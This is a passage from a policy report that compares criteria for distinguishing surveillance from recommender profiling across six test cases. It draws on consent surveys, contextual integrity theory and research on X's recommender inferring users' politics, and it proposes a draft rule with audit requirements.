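A policy that requires safeguards, such as rounding a phone's coordinates, must define which practices it covers. None of the definitions or laws discussed so far classifies all six test cases in a way most people would accept.

A workable criterion should classify the clear cases correctly. The video feed (A) seems clearly to be recommender profiling, because the service uses its log only to choose videos. The location broker (D), the face search engine (E) and the agency with the broker's data (F) seem clearly to be surveillance, because each lets somebody look up people who had no dealings with them. These classifications are still judgments, since the state-only definition of surveillance excludes D and E, and Lyon's includes A. The advertising network (B) and the assistant with advertisements (C) are harder to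 classify, so a good criterion should at least identify what people disagree about in those cases.

An auditor must also be able to check the criterion with evidence a company can supply. A company shouldn't be able to avoid the criterion by changing a label, such as by calling a phone's advertising identifier "anonymous".

### Who is watching, and how many people?

The type of actor is the easiest criterion to check, but it misclassifies D and E, where private customers can look up strangers. It is also easy to evade, since an agency could pay a contractor to hold the data and answer questions about it.

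Counting people doesn't separate the six cases, since all of them involve large populations. If a policy does count people, counting those in the records is better than counting those somebody searches for. A man who buys his former wife's location history from a broker is watching one person, but the broker could only sell it to him because it had recorded millions. A numerical limit could exempt a bakery with a list of email addresses, as long as a company can't get under the limit by splitting its records among subsidiaries.

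### Do people understand what they agree to?

Consent looks like a stronger criterion, because people generally object less to being recorded if they chose it. That depends on whether they know what they are choosing and can refuse.

*Americans Can't Consent* (2023), a report from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg School, tested the first condition with a 17-question true-or-false quiz on how companies may collect and use data. A nationally representative sample of 2,014 American adults took the quiz in the autumn of 2022. According to infoDOCKET's *Americans Don't Understand What Companies Can Do With Their Personal Data* (2023), 77 percent got nine or fewer answers right. Guessing every answer would give eight or nine right on average, though respondents could also say they didn't know. The survey also found that 56 percent misunderstood the term "privacy policy", often taking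 it to mean that a company won't share their data without permission.

Facebook paid for the survey with an unrestricted grant, but that is little reason to doubt the results, which hardly help a company that relies on its users' agreement. A better objection is that people can fail a quiz on privacy law and still understand a particular request for their data. Most viewers probably realize that a video service remembers what they watched, while very few could name the broker that receives data from their weather app.

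People also doubt that refusing would achieve much. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Americans Don't Understand What Companies Can Do With Their Personal Data* reports that the share of people resigned to losing control of their data rose from 58 percent in 2015 to 74 percent, and that only 14 percent trusted companies to use it in people's interests. *Behavioural Sciences and the Regulation of Privacy on the Internet* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2015) argues that people click OK on almost any request, especially if they can't use the service otherwise. Clearer notices may not help much. *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (Nissenbaum, 2011) objects that such notices still assume people can understand every relevant fact at the moment they are asked.

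Testing whether people can refuse profiling would be more practical than testing whether they consented to it. An auditor could open two accounts, turn profiling off in one, and check whether the company stops recording that account's activity. If a policy counted every click as consent, the broker would pass as soon as the weather app's terms mentioned "partners", and a company can always rewrite its terms to cover more. Requiring real understanding would make the video feed fail for many of its users, and an auditor can't easily find out what people understood.

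### Where the data comes from, and what it reveals

Whether a company uses outside data is a promising but incomplete criterion. It separates the video feed, which uses only its own records, from the broker, the face search engine and the agency, which all depend on data from services they don't run. But Google's Location History was first-party data, and police used it to find users who had been near a robbery. A video service that isn't allowed to buy a fitness app's records may also be able to turn them into first-party data by buying the company that owns the app.

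Sensitivity doesn't work by itself either, since hospitals hold some of the most sensitive records but aren't generally considered surveillance operations for treating patients. A list of protected topics also doesn't cover what companies can infer from other data. The American department store chain Target, for example, analysed what customers bought to identify those who were pregnant. A law that protected only records mentioning pregnancy would not have covered a file of purchases such as toiletries and vitamins.

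### What somebody can do with the records

An auditor could test whether somebody can look up what a particular person did, as the broker's customers can. Twenty volunteers could give the auditor their names, photographs and phone numbers, and the auditor could ask the company's staff to use these details to find each volunteer's history.

Such a test is useful because companies often describe their records as unreadable vectors. In *Encoded but Exposed*, Beková and Alves (2026) used descriptions from other sources to try to identify the films and books that a set of vectors represented. They often succeeded, and found that identifying the items could help to re-identify users from a few ratings. Removing titles and names from the original descriptions reduced the leak but didn't eliminate it, and it made the recommendations worse. The attack assumes that the attacker knows which language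 model produced the vectors, so it won't work against every company, but storing records as vectors shouldn't automatically exempt a company from the test.

The ability to look someone up is too broad a criterion for surveillance, because a bank has to be able to find a customer's account and a library has to know who borrowed a book. Searching for a person seems wrong when the reason is unrelated to the service they use.

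If surveillance is defined by whether outsiders get the data, the broker counts as surveillance and the bank and the library don't. But a secret police force that collected all its data itself and shared none of it wouldn't count either. A broker could also try to evade the definition by keeping the records and selling answers, such as whether a certain phone was at a certain clinic on Tuesday.

Whether data is used against a person's interests is the criterion that comes closest to what many people object to, but an auditor can't check for uses that a company hasn't planned yet. A city that recorded every resident's movements to time its traffic lights would pass this test until an official searched the records for people who had been at a protest.

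Retention is much easier to check, because an auditor can compare the oldest record in the system with the company's stated limit. But a short retention period doesn't rule out surveillance. A police camera could compare every face in a crowd with a list of activists, alert an officer to the matches and delete everything else within a second. A company could also delete a viewing log and keep the conclusion that the viewer is probably depressed.

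The last candidate is whether people can leave, which they can't do with a data broker they have never heard of. This criterion isn't enough, because it would also count an electricity supplier with no competitors as surveillance, even if it records only how much power its customers use. It would not count Location History as surveillance, because users could switch it off, even though the people police found with it hadn't agreed to take part in a search.

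### Does the use fit the setting?

Several of these counterexamples involve somebody using data in a setting where it doesn't belong. Helen Nissenbaum, an information scientist at Cornell Tech, has built a theory of privacy called contextual integrity around this idea. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) uses the theory to explain why surveillance in public can violate privacy.

This theory defines privacy as the flow of information according to the norms of its setting, such as medicine, school or friendship, rather than as secrecy. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes each flow with five parameters: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information moves. If ten shoppers each glance into someone's trolley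 on a different day, they learn no more in total than one company that records all ten trips, but the company is a different recipient and keeps what it sees.

The table applies the five parameters to a viewer who has been watching films about debt.

| Parameter | Suggesting another film | Selling the history to an insurer | Choosing a loan advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The viewer | The viewer | The viewer |
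| Sender | The viewer's app | The video service | The viewer's app |
| Recipient | The video service | The insurer | The video service |
| Type of information | Films watched | Films watched | Films watched |
| Transmission principle | In return for a personal feed | For money | In return for a personal feed |

The sale to the insurer changes three parameters, so it is probably a breach. The loan advertisement changes none, because the same data goes to the same company on the same terms and only the use is different. Nissenbaum's colleague Anupam Datta has urged her to add use as a parameter, and she wrote in 2019 that she was increasingly persuaded. The addition seems essential for recommender systems, because a company that profiles only its own users can do most of its harm without transferring the data.

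The theory handles inference better than a list of sensitive topics does. A shop that may know what a woman bought isn't automatically entitled to know that she is pregnant, and Nissenbaum thinks it may even be reasonable to restrict the shopping data because of what it reveals. But she concedes that norms apply to information that means something to people. Much of a recommender's raw data, such as mouse clicks or bare coordinates, has no such meaning until somebody interprets it, so the norms may not apply to it at all.

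If a new practice breaches existing norms, the next step is to consider whose interests it serves, how it affects values such as freedom and fairness, and whether it supports the purpose of the setting. For instance, patients who fear that their records will reach employers may avoid the doctor, which harms public health as well as their own. A new flow of information that does better than the old one on these points can be legitimate despite the breach.

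Critics doubt that an official could apply all this consistently. Nissenbaum has compared searching the web to using a library, whose staff keep borrowing records confidential. Prégent (2025), in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology*, replies that norms have authority because they developed in a particular setting, so a library's norms don't automatically apply to a search engine. The problem is at least as serious for an AI assistant, which people may treat as a search engine at one time and a therapist at another.

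The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, takes the library comparison further. Libraries ask for identification before they issue a card, so Google's lawyers could argue that Google may demand a driving licence before each search. Diamantis expects companies to win most such arguments, because they can afford better lawyers and contextual integrity leaves a great deal open to argument. He also describes a ratchet effect: if a court blocks a practice, the company can change it slightly and try again, but if a court allows it, people get used to it and it becomes part of the norms by which judges assess the next practice. Van de Poel (2022), in *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change*, likewise considers the theory inherently conservative, which could be a problem when technology raises new kinds of moral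 questions.

Nissenbaum answers that existing norms are only presumed sound, and that the second step can expose bad ones. This fairly answers the charge that she defends whatever is customary, but it doesn't help much with the charge of vagueness, since judges would have to weigh freedom against efficiency in the second step. The survey on resignation makes the ratchet look like a real danger, because if three in four people consider tracking inevitable, a survey of their expectations could easily find that tracking meets them.

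Diamantis concedes that contextual integrity may still be the best theory available. For a risk policy, it is probably more useful as a list of questions than as a verdict. A company can state who receives each type of data, on what terms and for what use, and an auditor can check whether the statement is true, without either of them first deciding whether a chatbot is more like a library or a doctor.

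### The six cases compared

In the table, "yes" means a criterion points towards surveillance. "Depends" means the answer depends on facts a company could supply. "Disputed" means people would disagree even if they had those facts.

| Criterion | A. Video feed | B. Advertising network | C. Assistant with advertisements | D. Location broker | E. Face search engine | F. Agency with the broker's data |
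|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A government is watching | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| The records cover many people | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People didn't agree | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| The data comes from outside services | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The data is sensitive | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Someone can look up one person | Depends | Depends | Depends | Yes | Yes | Yes |
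| Outsiders get data about individuals | No | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Someone is likely to use the data against people | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The company or agency keeps records longer than it needs them | Depends | Depends | Depends | Yes | Yes | Depends |
| Leaving one service doesn't stop it | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The use breaches the setting's norms | No | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Disputed |

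Consent is disputed in four cases for different reasons. Viewers of the feed (A) accepted its terms, but it may have started learning from them before they made any real choice. The advertising network (B) can cite the cookie banners that people clicked, though critics can reply that people accept banners whatever they say. The assistant's users (C) chose what to type, but perhaps not to have it influence advertisements a month later. People in the broker's files (D) gave an app permission to read their location, and whether that permission covers selling the data depends on how far the small print counts as consent.

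People disagree about how sensitive the feed's data is. A list of films can reveal something about a person's health, as when somebody watches six documentaries about one illness, even though it isn't a medical record.

People could disagree about whether the assistant gives outsiders data on individuals. The company may give advertisers only totals. But if it shows an advertisement only to people who seem to be planning a divorce, anyone who clicks through and gives the advertiser an email address also reveals, without realizing it, that they seem to be planning one.

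It is unclear whether the data is used against people in A, B and C, because the same profile can be used to help or harm them. A feed can suggest a good film or keep somebody up until three in the morning. An advertising network can show a person in debt an ad for a cheaper mortgage or for a loan at 40 percent interest. An assistant with data on its user's worries can recommend something helpful or something overpriced.

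The norms are contested in B because advertisers say tracking is now an ordinary part of the web, an example of Diamantis's ratchet. In C, the norms have hardly had time to form. In F, Nissenbaum would treat the need for a warrant as a transmission principle, which an agency bypasses when it buys the data. Supporters of the purchases reply that an agency doesn't breach a norm by buying data that anyone else can buy.

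Only the rows on searching and retention contain "Depends." An auditor can fill in those cells by checking which tools staff have and how old the oldest records are. This makes the two criteria more practical than consent, which people would still dispute even with more facts.

Three of the table's criteria classify all the clear cases correctly: outside data, access by outsiders, and the ability to leave. Each failed on an example that isn't in the table, which suggests that a policy should combine criteria.

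### Three ways to combine them

A bright-line ban prohibits a short list of practices outright, as the EU does with untargeted face scraping. Companies know which practices are banned, and they can't make one lawful by adding a consent box. Zuiderveen Borgesius argues that policymakers should consider banning particular kinds of targeting that society would be better off without, since giving people more choices has protected them poorly.

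The most serious objection to a ban is that it can legitimize any practice it narrowly fails to cover. If a policy banned the sale of location histories, a broker could use them to calculate a "reliability score" for each person, sell the scores, and tell customers that the scores complied with the policy. Lawmakers can ban the scores later, but by then the trade may have many customers and a lobby.

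A points threshold avoids relying on one definition. But because the criteria count equally, a company can keep a dangerous feature and still pass by giving up several minor ones. Suppose a policy gives one point for each "yes" in the seven rows on outside data, sensitivity, looking people up, access by outsiders, use against people, retention and leaving, and treats five or more points as surveillance. The location broker scores seven. If it deleted its records after a week, removed visits to clinics and places of worship, and set up one page where anybody can opt out, its score would fall to four and it would pass. It could still tell a man where his former wife slept last night, yet it would score no higher than a badly run video feed could.

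Under graded duties, every company that profiles people has some obligations, and they grow with the risk. This suits the disputed cases, because regulators can require the advertising network to reduce what it broadcasts without first deciding whether the practice is surveillance. The drawback is that the profiling may never stop, because a company can complete an assessment, hire an auditor and carry on, treating compliance as a routine expense.

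Graded duties can also dilute the term "surveillance". If a policy places a playlist on the lowest level of a "surveillance" scale and a database of protesters on the highest, people can no longer tell from the word which of them to worry about. A policy can avoid this by keeping the word for the practices it bans and calling the rest profiling. Combining a narrow ban with wider duties therefore looks better than any of the three methods alone, though it has some of the weaknesses of both.

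### A draft rule

The following draft is this report's own construction. No regulator or company has adopted it.

1. An organization must not search records on more than 100,000 people to find out what an identifiable person did, or to list the people who share a trait or visited a place, if people shared that data for a different purpose. It must not give others the means to do so. This policy calls such searches mass surveillance.
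2. Clause 1 does not apply if the people in the records specifically agreed to such searches, or if a court or another independent body approved the particular search in advance.
3. An organization may profile people to choose what they see if it uses only data from its own service, gives outsiders no data about individuals, lets people turn the profiling off, and deletes records that ranking no longer needs.
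4. Any other profiling on this scale requires an independent audit before it starts.
5. A code, vector or score counts as data about a person if somebody could link it to that person with reasonable effort.

The figure of 100,000 is arbitrary, but an auditor can check it. The draft doesn't mention AI because a broker could escape an AI-specific rule by using an ordinary database search. An AI developer could still adopt the draft as a condition for using its models.

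Under this rule, the video feed falls within clause 3 if it meets the four conditions. So does the assistant, as long as advertisers receive only totals. The advertising network uses outside data, so it needs an audit, and it would breach clause 1 if its bid requests let other companies look people up. The broker and the face search engine breach clause 1 no matter who their customers are. The agency breaches it too, unless a court approved its search.

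Clause 1 would apply to some people it shouldn't. The Belgian journalist who examined a broker's data to expose the trade would have broken it, so a policy would need an exception for reporting. Health officials who wanted to use phone records to trace an outbreak would have to get approval first, which could delay them. The opposite worry is that companies would present compliance with clause 3 as proof of good behaviour, which is the same objection raised earlier against bright lines.

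The rule depends on what companies can prove, and publishing source code wouldn't be enough. Bekavac and Mayer examined about 615,000 lines of code that X released and found 13 places where the running system relied on a model, setting or list that X hadn't published. They also found 36 references to missing settings in old code that the current feed no longer uses. An auditor who didn't check which code was still running could have reported all 36 as settings X was withholding. Outsiders also generally can't confirm that the code a company publishes is the code it runs. An auditor would therefore need evidence from the live system.

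| What the company claims | Evidence it would have to supply |
|---|---|
| It uses only its own data | A list of every data source, and access to the live system to check for others |
| Outsiders get no data about individuals | A list of every recipient, the contracts, and records of what left the company's servers |
| Staff don't search for people | A log of staff searches, and the results of the test with volunteers |
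| People can turn profiling off | Test accounts, with what the company recorded before and after the change |
| It deletes old records | The oldest records in the system, including backups and inferred traits |
| It doesn't label people's politics or health | The live settings, the definitions of all labels, a sample of stored ones, and a list of the systems that receive the logs |

Most of the last row comes from what Bekavac and Mayer say a researcher would need to learn what X does with its political labels. EU law lets approved researchers request data that the largest platforms don't publish, although it doesn't name source code. Outside the EU, a policy would have to create a similar power to request data or make providing the evidence a condition of a contract.

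### A feed that learns politics and shares nothing

Suppose a social network chooses posts using only what its members do on the network. It buys no data, sells none and shows no ads. It deletes its logs after a year, and members can switch to a feed without profiling. It has never asked anybody about politics and has no political labels. This network fully satisfies clause 3.

X's recommender may have inadvertently learned its users' politics. *Recommender system in X inadvertently profiles ideological positions of users* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2026) drew on 682 volunteers in France, who installed a browser extension that recorded the accounts X suggested they follow. The researchers used more than 2.5 million suggestions to estimate the positions of about 26,500 users in X's embedding, its internal map of users. They then looked for the direction on this map that best matched users'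 left-right political positions, which other researchers had estimated for about 8,200 of them. The correlation was 0.887, where 1 would be a perfect match. The equivalent correlations for age and gender were 0.562 and 0.384.

The researchers reconstructed the map from outside, so X's real one may differ. Their estimates of people's political positions came from which politicians those people follow, and X's recommender also learns from follows, so some of the match is unsurprising. But the basic result is plausible for other services. *How do recommender systems learn political opinions?* (Faverjon, Cointet and Ramaciotti) reports a partly simulated experiment in which recommenders formed such maps from minimal data that platforms commonly have.

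The imaginary network therefore needs only one more step to produce a list of its members' politics. An employee could take a few hundred members whose views are public, find the direction that separates left from right, and sort everybody else along it. That search would break clause 1, but the network breaks no clause until somebody runs it, even though a government could later order the company to hand over the result. The network could also use the hidden direction itself, for example to show discouraging stories to one side on election day. Clause 3 would allow this, because it lets the network choose what people see, using its own data and telling nobody.

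So the draft needs another clause:

6. An organization must not use behaviour to label, group or target people by politics, religion, health or sexual orientation unless they ask it to. It must test with volunteers whether its models sort people by these traits, and remove whatever its service doesn't need.

The volunteers are necessary because an auditor can't tell whether a model has learned people's politics without knowing the politics of some of them, and requiring a company to collect everybody's would be perverse. Removing the political information may also be feasible. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti explored ways of limiting it that they say might keep the recommendations relevant.

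Clause 6 would prohibit the election-day trick, but a company could try to evade it by relabeling the groups. It could target "community 4,817", where nearly everybody votes the same way, and say that it never used politics. The test with volunteers would expose the overlap between the community and a political group, but a policy would also have to set a limit on that overlap. A limit strict enough to catch every disguised political group would probably also prohibit targeting the readers of most newspapers.

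The clause also can't remove evidence of members' politics from the log. If a member reads the same left-wing magazine every morning, the log records it, and anyone with access could use a language model to guess that member's views from the titles alone, whatever the company had removed from its vectors. The company could protect its members better by deleting that record after a month, or by keeping it on their phones, than by promising never to infer their politics.
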